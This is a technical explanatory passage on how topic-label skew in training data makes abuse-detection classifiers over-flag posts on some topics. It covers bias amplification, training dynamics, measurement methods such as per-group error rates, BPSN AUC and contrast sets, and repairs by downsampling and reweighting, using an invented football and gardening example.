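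Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived the general result for this setting. Let π be the base rate, L = ln [π/(1 − π)] its log-odds and d the distance between the two means. The best possible classifier then assigns the more common label to a share of texts equal to

π·Φ(L/d + d/2) + (1 − π)·Φ(L/d − d/2)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. L is divided by d, so halving the distance doubles the influence of the base rate. At π = 1/2, L is zero and the classifier assigns each label half the time, so the amplification disappears. A base rate of 3/4, which few people would call a severe skew, is enough to make the classifier assign the common label nearly always if the means are only 1/2 apart. Leino and colleagues saw the effect in real data as well. In a dataset on drug consumption, 78% of the cases carried the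 common label, and a classifier of the type their formula describes assigned it about 12 percentage points more often than that.

This part of the amplification comes from correct reasoning about weak evidence, and removing it increases total errors. Another part comes from weighing evidence incorrectly and can be removed without increasing errors. Naive Bayes classifiers show this most clearly because they treat words as independent clues. If every football post contains "football", "match" and "referee" and no gardening post does, the classifier counts the same evidence three times. It adds ln 9 for each word and puts the odds of abuse at 729 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Leino and colleagues found a subtler fault in logistic regression trained by gradient descent. When training data was limited, the model gave too much weight to weakly predictive features. If more of these features pointed to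 one label than to the other, it over-predicted that label even though the two were equally common. More data reduced the effect. Topic words fit this description well because there are many of them and, in a skewed topic, they all point to the same label.

Grunenwald and colleagues used the biographies to test the role of weak evidence. They picked pairs of occupations, made gender agree with occupation in 80% to 99% of the training biographies, and completely reversed the link in the test data. Accuracy fell to an average of 28.3% for the five pairs with the most similar biographies, such as physician and nurse, and 58.4% for the five most dissimilar pairs, such as rapper and nurse. The formula would lead us to expect this gap, since a nurse's work is harder to distinguish from a physician's than from a rapper's. But the fit is loose. Accuracy among the dissimilar pairs ranged from 39.8%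 to 77.3%, and Grunenwald and colleagues note that similarity does not fully account for the reliance on gender.

As more of the training texts were also mislabelled at random, the classifiers relied more on the planted cue. Random mislabelling makes the real evidence less reliable but leaves the cue as it was. Careless labelling therefore does more harm in a skewed dataset than you would expect from its error rate.

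### Why training finds the topic early

So far we have assumed an ideal classifier that knows all the probabilities. A real classifier has to learn them by adjusting its weights, and the topic is likely to be among the first things it learns.

The skew leads to wrong answers partly because the topic explains so much of the label. A model that scores every post 0.5 has an average log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. In the invented example, learning the base rates of the two topics lowers the loss to 0.325, while learning to use the evidence scores perfectly but ignoring the topic lowers it to 0.356. The topic alone therefore reduces the loss slightly more than everything else in the post. Using both lowers it to about 0.18.

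The acceptable football posts do little to keep the weight for football low. With log loss, each football post changes that weight in proportion to the difference between its label (1 for abusive, 0 for acceptable) and its current score. At the start all scores are 0.5, so the 900 abusive posts raise the weight by 0.5 units each and the 100 acceptable ones lower it by 0.5 units each, a net rise of 400. As the weight grows, each abusive post has less influence and each acceptable one has more. If topic is the model's only feature, the two sides balance when the score reaches 0.9, because each acceptable post then has nine times the influence of an abusive one, but there are nine times as many abusive posts (900 × 0.1 = 100 × 0.9).

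Topic words are also common. "Football" may occur in most of the 1,000 football posts, whereas a particular insult may occur in only 20, and a word's weight changes only when a text contains it. The review *Position* (2026) reports that networks learn differences between class averages before more complex statistics, and that language models' predictions follow single-word frequencies very early in training. It also raises the possibility that networks have no bias toward simplicity as such and just learn whatever patterns occur disproportionately often. Under either explanation, a network would learn topic words early, because they are both simple and common.

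Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved a version of this for a simplified model of a neural network. Let α be the share of training examples in which the misleading feature agrees with the label, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the misleading feature and the real one. If

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

then there is a period at the start of training in which the expected loss is below ln 2 for every example that follows the pattern and above ln 2 for every exception. A loss of ln 2 is what a coin toss would give, so early training makes the classifier worse than chance on the exceptions. In the invented set α is 0.9, and the condition holds once the topic is 1.25 times as strong as the real evidence. If the split within each topic were 55 to 45, the topic would have to be ten times as strong. On photographs of birds,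 Fazla and Hashemi saw the same order in a full-sized network, whose output responded to the background well before it responded to the bird.

Whether a network learns the misleading feature first depends on which feature is easier to learn. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) inverted some of the images in a standard collection so that inversion matched the label 80% of the time. Inversion is much easier to recognize than the object in the picture. Their networks quickly became accurate on the images that followed the pattern, while accuracy on the exceptions started very low and climbed slowly, so amplification was strongest early in training. When they swapped the roles, making inversion the label and the object the misleading feature, the networks' early predictions were less biased than the data. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023)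 similarly found, using medical and other images, that misleading features did harm only if they were easier to learn than the real ones.

In much abuse detection, topic is probably easier for a classifier to learn than abuse. A few nouns can identify the topic, whereas more than half of the abusive tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data contained no word from a lexicon of abuse. Abuse could well be easier to learn where it consists of slurs.

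The exceptions can take a long time to catch up. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, trained an image classifier on the majority of its data alone and then continued on all of it, including a minority of about 3%. It took another 469 passes through the data to reach the solution that fits everyone, although the weights of the two solutions differed by only 0.6%. Near the majority's solution the loss is almost flat, so each step is tiny. A developer who watches the average loss would see it level off and might reasonably stop there. (A large network can also fit the exceptions by memorizing them, which does not help with new ones.)

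Researchers disagree about whether networks are limited to simple features. In 2020, Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles so that either half was enough to predict the label perfectly, and every network they trained ignored the photograph. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated this test and found networks that do use the photograph. The choice of optimizer, the rule for adjusting a network in response to its errors, also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a misleading pixel to images of digits. When the pixel was faint, standard gradient descent did better than the newer Muon optimizer because it concentrated on the digit as the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent concentrated on the pixel, and Muon, which learns both features at about the same time,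 did better.

Adding more data with the same skew does not cure the problem. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. That description includes a fixed number of bits for the model, plus some bits per example for whatever the model fails to predict. With few examples, the model's own bits make up most of the total, so a simple model that relies on a crude cue gives the shortest description. With more examples, a complex model can save more bits through better predictions than it adds. In the paper's tests on coloured digits, networks moved from crude cues to better ones at roughly the amount of data the theory predicted. More data therefore helps when the real evidence predicts the labels better than the crude cue does. But with enough data, the shortest description comes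 from the model that uses every predictive cue, including cues that will fail elsewhere.

In the football data, using the topic as evidence reduces log loss by 0.17 nats per post, or about a quarter of a bit. Over 2,000 posts that saves about 500 bits, far more than it takes to describe one extra weight. Over 20,000 posts the saving grows to about 5,000 bits, so more data from the same source would never make it worthwhile to drop the topic.

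Most of this work on the order of learning used images, and the theorems concern simplified networks. Text experiments by Chew and colleagues and by Grunenwald and colleagues show that classifiers end up relying on such words, but provide less evidence about when during training this happens.

### When using the topic is right

A serious objection to calling any of this a fault is that using the topic can reduce errors. If 90% of football posts really are abusive, a classifier that uses this fact makes 70 errors per 1,000 posts, compared with 159 for one that doesn't. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) makes the same point about pictures of boats. A blue background doesn't make something a boat, but it is a useful clue as long as boats tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

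It is true that no rule can make fewer total errors than one that combines the true base rate with the true log-likelihood ratio. But the objection holds only if the texts in use have the same base rates as the training data and a false positive does as much harm as a false negative.

Let b be the share of football posts that are abusive when the classifier is in use. The classifier trained on the 90% data labels a fraction 0.46 + 0.52b of football posts correctly, while one that ignores the topic labels 84% correctly whatever b is. The two are equally accurate at about b = 0.73, so using the topic improves accuracy only if more than about 73% of football posts are abusive. A developer can be fairly confident of this for a while if the training posts were a random sample of the platform, but has no reason to believe it if they came from a list of search terms.

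Researchers on text classification call this change confounding shift. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) defines it as a difference between training and use in the label shares within subgroups, which in that paper are sources of text. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) isolated the effect by changing those shares between training and test while keeping the overall share of each label and each subgroup fixed. If the same were done to the invented set, with football falling to 10% abusive and gardening rising to 90%, the totals would stay at 1,000 and 1,000, but the ideal classifier's accuracy would fall from 93% to 51%. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) supplies software for testing text classifiers when the mix of labels from each source changes.

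Grunenwald and colleagues planted misleading cues in book reviews, news articles and film plots in three different ways. They then compared ordinary training with a method that penalizes cues whose link to the label varies between parts of the training data. When the test data matched the training data, the method was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. When they reversed the link between cue and label, it was 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate. A developer would see losses like these if the link stayed the same, but the gains would usually be smaller, because a complete reversal is about the worst thing that can happen.

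Wang and Culotta point out that developers can't tell which situation they are in from a test set drawn from the same collection as the training set. In another paper, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), they instead tested sentiment classifiers on reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the verdict. Accuracy was 10% to 37% lower than on the originals. One classifier had learned to treat the word "free" as a sign of a negative review, because many reviewers who disliked a book mentioned that they had got it for free.

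If only the base rate has changed and the developer knows the new one, they can correct the base-rate term after training. This restores the smallest possible number of errors, though the number of errors may not be the right thing to minimize.

When one kind of error is more harmful than the other, the best rule is to flag a post if its log-odds of abuse exceed ln (harm of a false positive / harm of a false negative). If wrongly removing a post is nine times as harmful as leaving an abusive one up, that threshold is ln 9, which exactly cancels the base rate for football, so the classifier should behave as if the topic were evenly split. The same ratio raises the gardening threshold to a score of 2.2, where the classifier misses 88% of the abuse. A ratio that protects football fans can therefore leave gardeners worse off, and a developer who cares about both has to specify how harmful each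 error is on each topic.

Some people object to unequal error rates whatever the total number of errors. In the invented example, an acceptable football post has a 54% chance of removal and an acceptable gardening post 1.8%, though the people who wrote them behaved equally well. Applying an evidence threshold of 0 to both topics makes all the error rates 16%, but raises the number of errors on the 2,000 posts from about 140 to about 317. The classifier misses about 127 more abusive football posts and wrongly flags about 127 more acceptable gardening posts, while avoiding only about 76 errors on the two smaller groups. Ravuru and Srivastava saw a similar trade-off in one of their attempts to weaken the link between identity and toxicity. Compared with a version built on insult words, the classifier was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones for all eight identities.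 The people who mention their identity may well be the same people who are attacked for it, so it isn't obvious which version serves them better.

Equal error rates also conflict with calibration, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies. A classifier that ignores the topic gives a score of 0.5 to every post whose evidence is evenly balanced. But 90% of football posts with that score are abusive, compared with 10% of gardening posts, so a moderator who took the score at face value would badly misjudge both. Hall and colleagues describe the same conflict for groups of people, where pushing a model's bias below that of its data can mean treating similarly qualified members of two groups differently. As long as the base rates truly differ and the evidence is imperfect, a developer has to choose between scores that are accurate within each topic and decisions that wrongly flag acceptable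 posts at the same rate across topics.

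## How can the fault be found and measured?

A developer who suspects the football error can check for it in four steps: assign each text a topic, count the labels within each topic, measure the classifier's errors separately for each group, and test the classifier on matched pairs (two texts on the same topic, in similar words, that carry different labels). Counting labels requires no classifier and takes minutes once the texts have topics. The last two steps need more labelled texts, but without those steps the developer can't tell whether the classifier has learned the skew.

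### Giving every text a topic

Sometimes the topic comes with the text, as a forum section, a hashtag or the search term used to find it. Such metadata takes no extra work to collect, but many texts have none.

A topic model can identify the topics in a dataset, as it did for Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko on Wikipedia. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, ran one on 75,023 tweets. They tried between 10 and 60 topics, settled on 30, and each read the most typical words and tweets of every topic. They agreed on names for 23, including weather, food and American politics. The other seven made little sense, which they describe as typical. They also warn that tweets are not ideal for the method because they are so short.

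Two topics that were particularly common in abusive tweets were named "cursing" and "cursing and porn", neither of which is a subject. A topic model groups texts by shared words, including swear words, so some of its groups can amount to the label itself. A developer who "corrected" the skew in such a group would teach the classifier that insults are harmless. The cursing topic did point to a real problem, though, because it was strongly associated with African-American English and Davidson and Bhattacharya doubted that its most typical tweets were meant as abuse. Part of its skew may therefore come from how labellers reacted to dialect. Davidson and Bhattacharya also gave the topic model the abuse labels, which can influence the grouping. Leaving the labels out is safer when measuring skew.

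The alternative is to ask someone what each text is about. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had people record which genders, religions and other identities each of 450,000 online comments referred to. This catches a comment about same-sex marriage that contains none of the listed words. A language model can now do this cheaply. It should not see the labels, and someone should check a few hundred of its answers by hand, because mistakes that depend on the label are especially damaging. For example, if the model classes angry gardening posts as "disputes with neighbours", gardening posts will seem less angry than they are.

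### Counting labels within topics

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure that Wiegand and colleagues used to rank words, works for topics too. For abuse and football in the invented set it is

PMI = ln [P(abusive, football) / (P(abusive) × P(football))] = ln [0.45 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59

A PMI of zero would mean that football posts are abusive as often as other posts. The PMI for acceptable football posts is ln (0.05/0.25), or −1.61. Averaging the PMI over all 2,000 posts gives the mutual information between topic and label, about 0.37 nats. This equals the amount by which the topic alone lowered the log loss in the earlier calculation.

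PMI has an awkward weakness when developers use it to rank words. A word that occurs once, in an abusive post, has a PMI of ln 2, or 0.69, which puts it above "football". Researchers usually deal with this by ignoring words below some arbitrary count. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the cut-off with a statistical test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of posts that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them that are abusive, and p₀ is the expected share if the word carried no information (0.5 in the invented set). The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, and it shrinks as n grows. When a developer tests thousands of words, some will reach a high z by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their accepted false-alarm risk of 1% by the 28,000 words they tested, so z has to exceed about 5.

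| Invented word | Posts | Share abusive | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "football" | 1,000 | 90% | 0.59 | 25.3 |
| "offside" | 20 | 90% | 0.59 | 3.6 |
| "crossbar" | 1 | 100% | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| "they" | 1,000 | 60% | 0.18 | 6.3 |

"Offside" fails the test, and would fail even if all 20 posts were abusive. "They" passes, although PMI would rank it low. Topics are easier to test than words because there are fewer of them. With 30 topics, the threshold drops to about 3.4, so a topic with 18 abusive texts out of 20 would pass.

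On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MultiNLI, the test found far more suspect words than PMI had, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "there". To see whether a trained model used these words, Gardner and colleagues gave it single words as input. The model gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with a high z than for words with a low z. They admit that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the result only suggests, and doesn't establish, how the model treats these words in whole sentences.

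The choice of p₀ matters more than the arithmetic. Gardner and colleagues use an even split because they hold that no single word should predict the answer in a task that requires understanding language. They accept that "amazing" may well be more common in positive reviews, but think a model that relies on it has learned reviewers' habits. For a moderator's more practical purpose, the better p₀ is the rate of abuse among posts on the topic in a random sample from actual use. With that choice, z for football is over 120 if 5% of football posts on the platform are abusive, and zero if 90% are.

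More data from the same collection procedure doesn't reduce the skew. Suppose a collector starts from an evenly split pool and discards each acceptable football post with probability r. Gardner and colleagues show that the share of abusive posts settles at 1/(2 − r), so a collector who discards 89% of the acceptable posts ends up with the same 90% as in the invented set. Collecting more posts only raises z. Because a word found in 100,000 posts, 51% of them abusive, also has a z above 6, the developer should also check the shares themselves.

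### Errors in each group

A topic's false positive rate is the share of its acceptable texts that the classifier flags, and its false negative rate is the share of its harmful texts that the classifier misses. The invented classifier's rates were 54% and 1.8% on football, and 1.8% and 54% on gardening, so its worst-group accuracy was 46%.

Accuracy within each topic shows none of this, because it is 93% for both topics. It can even be the same for a skewed classifier as for one that ignores the topic, as happens at the break-even base rate of about 73%. On 1,000 football posts with that base rate, the skewed classifier wrongly flags about 103 more acceptable posts than the topic-blind one but misses about 103 fewer abusive posts.

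Dixon and colleagues condensed the error rates for many groups into one number, the error-rate equality difference. For false positives it is

Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

where FPR is the false positive rate over all texts and FPRₜ is the rate for texts containing term t. The version for false negatives has the same form. The sum is zero if every term has the same rate, and for the two invented topics it is 0.52. Dixon and colleagues computed it on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, which they made by slotting about 50 identity terms into templates. After they added acceptable examples to the training data, the figure for false positives fell from 74.13 to 52.94. With 50 terms the sum for one classifier can't exceed 50, so these are probably totals over the ten copies of each classifier that they trained, and the 29% fall is more informative than either figure.

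A single sum doesn't show which topics have the problem. Chance deviations in either direction also add to it, so noise can look like bias. If a classifier wrongly flagged exactly 16% of acceptable texts on each of 50 topics, testing it on 20 such texts per topic would still give a sum of about 3.3.

Unequal error rates don't prove a fault either. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups whose data differ, however much data it has. It recommends adjusting for a known difference, such as the base rate, before comparing groups, and checking whether scores mean the same thing in every group. For football, the second check means taking posts from actual use that the classifier scored near 0.9 and counting how many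 are abusive. If about 90% are, the classifier is using a true base rate. If only 5% of football posts on the platform are abusive, about 5% of those high-scoring posts will be too, which exposes the fault. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because Pfohl and colleagues note that a poorly fitted model can also pass.

### When all the scores on a topic are too high

Error rates depend on the threshold, but many platforms use the scores directly to decide what moderators see first. The usual threshold-free measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abusive text scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

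AUC within a topic can't detect the football error, because the skew adds 2.2 to the log-odds of every football post and so leaves their order unchanged. In an artificial example by Dixon and colleagues, comments containing "short" all scored too high, yet the AUC among them was 0.93, the same as for "tall" and "average". The AUC for the three sets combined was 0.79, because some harmless comments about short people scored higher than toxic ones about others.

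Their solution was pinned AUC, which is the AUC of a mixture of equal numbers of texts from the group and from the whole dataset. It was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the others. But pinned AUC also depends on the balance of labels in the test set, as its inventors soon showed in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They deleted half of the non-toxic template sentences containing "gay". The classifier, an early version of Perspective, was unchanged, but its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, one for each way of pairing toxic and non-toxic texts from inside and outside the group. The weights are the numbers of pairs, so deleting non-toxic sentences about gay people removes the pairs that the classifier gets wrong.

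Borkan and colleagues therefore report the component AUCs separately. Subgroup AUC uses only texts from the group. BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless texts from the group with toxic texts from elsewhere, and a low value warns of false positives. BNSP AUC compares toxic texts from the group with harmless texts from elsewhere, and a low value warns of false negatives. For football posts in the invented example, the measures come out as follows:

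| Measure for football | Classifier that uses the topic | Classifier that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| Pinned AUC, labels even in each topic | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Pinned AUC, labels skewed as in training | 0.97 | 0.92 |

On the skewed test set, pinned AUC ranks the faulty classifier above the sound one. BPSN AUC doesn't change with the label mix, and its value of 0.44 means that an acceptable football post scores higher than an abusive gardening post more often than not. The early version of Perspective had a similar BPSN AUC, 0.43, on template sentences containing "homosexual", though its subgroup AUC was 0.98.

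A later version raised that BPSN AUC to 0.91, but the scores were still shifted. Borkan and colleagues measured the shift with the average equality gap, which compares texts with the same label inside and outside the group and ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. For non-toxic sentences containing "homosexual", the gap fell only from 0.5 to 0.45. A non-toxic sentence with the word still scored higher than a non-toxic sentence without it about 95% of the time, though it rarely scored higher than a toxic one. Whether this matters depends on where the platform sets its threshold.

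### Tests that break the link between topic and label

A random test set from the same source as the training data has the same skew, so a classifier can score well on it by relying on the topic. One remedy is to resample the test set with different label mixes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* did this with classifiers trained on data in which a label was about four times as common in one source as in the other. The size of the change in the mix accounted for 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on three datasets, but worst-group accuracy on the training mix did not predict worst-group accuracy when the link between source and label was reversed. A fixed classifier's accuracy on, say, acceptable posts from one source shouldn't depend on how many of them are in the test. The groups were therefore probably whole sources with both labels mixed together, and accuracy measured that way hides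 the football error.

If there are too few minority-label texts to resample, people can write more. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked researchers who knew a dataset well to make small edits to its test texts, usually so that the correct label changed. The edited versions of one original form a contrast set. Because the edits keep most of the wording, any misleading cue stays in place while the label changes. A classifier that relies only on the topic gets exactly one text right in each pair of an original and an edited version with the opposite label.

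Gardner and colleagues also counted how often a model was right on both an original text and all its edited versions. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and it got both right in 77.8% of cases. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.1%. People did almost equally well on original and edited reviews (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews weren't simply harder. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. The researchers made their edits without using a model, since that would have tailored the test to one model's mistakes.

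A developer should score the original and edited posts together, because only the combined set has an even mix of labels. If the developer draws 100 football posts from the skewed source and edits each one to reverse its correct label, 90% of the edited posts will be acceptable. The invented classifier would get 93% of the originals and 51% of the edits right, or 72% overall. Good results on a contrast set also prove less than bad ones, as Gardner and colleagues stress, because nobody can write every variation.

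Dixon and colleagues' template sentences instead change the group and keep the label. This directly measures how much a topic changes the score, but few natural sentences make sense about both football and gardening. Templates can also be too easy for the classifier. Borkan and colleagues found more bias on real comments than on template sentences.

### How many texts are enough?

A skewed topic has few texts with the minority label, so error estimates are least certain where the fault is likely to be. A random test set of 200 posts with the invented mix would contain about 10 acceptable football posts. Even if it contained 20 and the classifier got 10 of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from roughly 30% to 70%. If the classifier made no errors on those 20, the result would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

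For an error rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 texts and 5 points with 400. Comparing two topics takes fewer texts when the gap between their error rates is large. About 20 acceptable posts per topic would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 54% and 16%, whereas a gap between 10% and 5% would take about 430 per topic. A reasonable target is therefore 100 texts for each combination of topic and label, and several hundred where a decision depends on a difference of a few points. At the invented mix, a developer would have to label about 2,000 random posts to find 100 acceptable football posts, or 1,000 if they labelled only football posts. Picking posts by the classifier's scores would be quicker but would bias the estimate. Several posts by one author provide less information than the same number by different people.

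Recent work on auditing, mostly outside text classification, gives similar numbers. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap of 15 percentage points in a group and detected it in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. It recommends treating a group too small to test as unresolved rather than assuming it is fine. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the smallest disparity an audit could detect at each group size, so a developer can check in advance whether a test is worth running.

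*Same Model, Different People* (2026) computed error rates only for groups with at least 100 records, including at least 30 with each label. These minimums are low, since a 50% error rate measured on 30 texts has a margin of error of about 17 points. Changing only the numerical settings used to run a model reversed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval included the pass mark, but none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

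A large random audit can miss a high failure rate in a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system that fails on 2% of cases in general but on 15% of cases in a group that makes up 1% of the total. An audit of 400 random cases would pass it 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 would pass it almost every time, because the overall failure rate is low. Checking the small group properly would take 31,200 random cases, about 312 of them from that group.

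### Which groups to compare

Measuring accuracy over broad groups can hide a fault. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) split CivilComments by label and specific identity, keeping only groups with at least 100 comments. Its classifier correctly classified 60.1% of non-toxic comments that mentioned Muslims and 44.0% of those that mentioned Black people. A single group for "any identity" would have averaged these figures with higher ones.

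The more groups a developer checks, the more likely it is that at least one will score badly by chance. If a classifier is 84% accurate on each of 50 groups and the developer tests 20 texts from each, the lowest measured accuracy will usually be 65% or less. The developer should pick out the suspicious groups using one half of the test data and measure them again on the other half.

An accuracy gap between groups can also suggest the wrong cause. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) arranged CivilComments so that mentions of gender were correlated with the toxicity label, more strongly in comments that did not mention religion. On test data with the same skew, accuracy differed by 9.5 percentage points depending on whether a comment mentioned religion, but by only 1.6 depending on whether it mentioned gender. A developer looking at those figures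 would have blamed religion rather than the correlation between gender and the label.

Choosing groups for the repair by the visible gap would have been a mistake. Alloula and colleagues repeated the experiment on three image datasets, with other attributes in place of gender and religion, and tried to repair the classifiers using different groupings. Before any repair, the lowest accuracy across the groups with the visible gap averaged 70.5%. With two methods that give some groups more weight in training, it fell to 69.4% when they used those same groups for the repair, and rose to 77.9% when they used groups that combined the attribute responsible for the gap with the label. Using random groups generally made the results worse. Splitting the groups more finely made no significant difference, and the methods still worked when up to about 10% of the group annotations were wrong.

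Their explanation is that reweighting can help only if the chosen groups allow it to undo the link. In the invented set, weighting the two topics equally does as little as balancing the labels did, but weighting the four combinations of topic and label equally removes the skew. Alloula and colleagues knew where to look because they had built the link themselves, but a developer with real data usually doesn't know.

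Sometimes the data can't separate two explanations. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written Russian text, found more false positives on formal writing by people. The dataset's 167 formal texts were also its science texts, so nobody could tell whether style or genre was responsible. A developer whose football posts all come from one forum has the same problem and needs football posts from elsewhere.

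Giving a weak group a larger share of the training data is not guaranteed to help. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that a group's share is crucial to its accuracy in some cases and makes no difference in others. The paper proposes predicting which case applies from how well the model's internal representation separates the groups. A developer can check this before paying for new data or discarding old data.

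## What do downsampling and reweighting gain, and what do they cost?

Once a developer knows which topics are skewed, the easiest repair is to rebalance the posts already in the dataset. The developer can discard majority-label posts (downsampling), draw minority-label posts more often during training (upsampling), or give errors on minority-label posts more weight (reweighting). On average, all three give the classifier the same training objective, but they behave differently when data is scarce or when the network is large enough to memorize its training set. None of them adds information about minority-label posts.

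### Three ways to even out a topic

To downsample the football posts, the developer keeps all 100 acceptable posts and a random 100 of the 900 abusive ones, and discards the other 800 before training. For gardening, the developer discards 800 acceptable posts instead. That leaves 400 of the 2,000 posts, 100 in each group.

Upsampling keeps all 2,000 football posts. To draw a football post, the training procedure picks one of the two labels with equal probability, then picks a random post with that label. Each acceptable football post therefore appears nine times as often as each abusive one.

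Reweighting also keeps every post but draws them all equally often. It multiplies the loss on each post by a weight that is inversely proportional to the size of the post's group:

w_g = N / (G × n_g)

Here N is the number of posts, G the number of groups and n_g the number of posts in group g. In the invented set, the weight is 2,000/(4 × 100) = 5 for acceptable football posts and abusive gardening posts, and 2,000/(4 × 900) = 0.56 for the rest.

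Reweighting, upsampling and downsampling all minimize the same loss in expectation. Ordinary training minimizes Σ (n_g/N) L_g, where L_g is the average loss in group g, so abusive football posts count for 45% and acceptable ones for 5%. Reweighting changes this sum to (1/G) Σ L_g, in which each group counts for a quarter. Upsampling draws from each group a quarter of the time, so its expected loss per draw is the same. Downsampling also has this expected loss, because the average loss on 100 random posts from group g is L_g in expectation.

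All three set the base rate of abuse in football text to 50%. This removes the 2.2 that the topic added to the log-odds of abuse and brings both error rates in the invented example to 16%. On a platform where most football text is abusive, the classifier's scores would no longer match observed frequencies, but a correction after training can restore the match.

Most published experiments make every group the same size, which wastes data when there are many topics. If one topic out of 30 has only five acceptable posts, equal groups would leave 300 posts in total. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* warns of this problem with rare categories. Balancing the labels within each topic while letting topics differ in size removes the link between topic and label just as well, and it discards data only from the skewed topics.

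Terminology varies between papers. Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" for upsampling. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) uses "subsetting" for downsampling and "upweighting" for reweighting.

### What balancing costs in data

Downsampling leaves 200 of the 1,000 football posts. Reweighting keeps all 1,000, but they are worth less than 1,000 equally weighted posts because a few of them dominate the result. The effective sample size measures this loss:

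(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If each of the 900 abusive football posts has a weight of 1 and each of the 100 acceptable ones has a weight of 9, the effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights) is (900 + 900)² / (900 × 1 + 100 × 81) = 3,240,000/9,000 = 360.

Reweighting does better than downsampling here because the classifier learns from all 900 abusive posts. Both methods have the same 100 acceptable posts, so with an even balance the effective sample size can't exceed 400, however many abusive posts there are. Collecting another 8,100 abusive football posts would raise it only from 360 to 396.

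Downsampling also loses rare wording. If an insult occurs in 9 of the 900 abusive football posts and only 100 of those posts are kept, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the 9 will be among them. If the insult occurs only in football posts, the training data will then contain no examples of it.

The effective sample shrinks as the training mix gets further from the target. Suppose a random sample shows that 5% of football posts on the platform are abusive, and the developer wants to match that rate instead of an even split. The weights are then 0.05/0.9 = 0.056 for abusive posts and 0.95/0.1 = 9.5 for acceptable ones. The 100 acceptable posts carry 95% of the weight, so the effective sample size drops to 111.

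Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, argue that the usual weights are therefore too extreme for a limited dataset. They worked out the best weights for a linear regression with two groups. Weights far from the target mix bias the model, while weights far from the training mix make it depend too much on a few examples. The second effect adds an error of

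σ² [p²/p_tr + (1 − p)²/(1 − p_tr)] (d + 1)/n

where p is the share of the total weight given to the small group, p_tr is that group's share of the training data, n is the number of examples, d is the number of features and σ² is the noise. With p = 0.5 and p_tr = 0.1, the bracket equals 2.78, and 1,000/2.78 is again 360. The total error is smallest at

p* = (p_te + η p_tr)/(1 + η), with η = σ²(d + 1) / [n Δ² p_tr(1 − p_tr)]

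where p_te is the small group's share in use and Δ is the difference between the groups. Take σ = Δ = 1, a small group that makes up 10% of the training data, and an even target. With 100 features and 1,000 examples, the small group should get 29% of the weight instead of 50%. With 100,000 examples it should get 49.6%, so the correction hardly matters for large datasets.

Text classifiers are more complicated than this regression, so Holstege and colleagues tune the weights using a held-out part of the training data. They train on the rest with provisional weights, then adjust those weights to lower the loss on the held-out part. On image and text benchmarks, this generally improved both worst-group and weighted average accuracy, and it helped most when the dataset or its minority groups were small.

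### Why weights can fade in a large network

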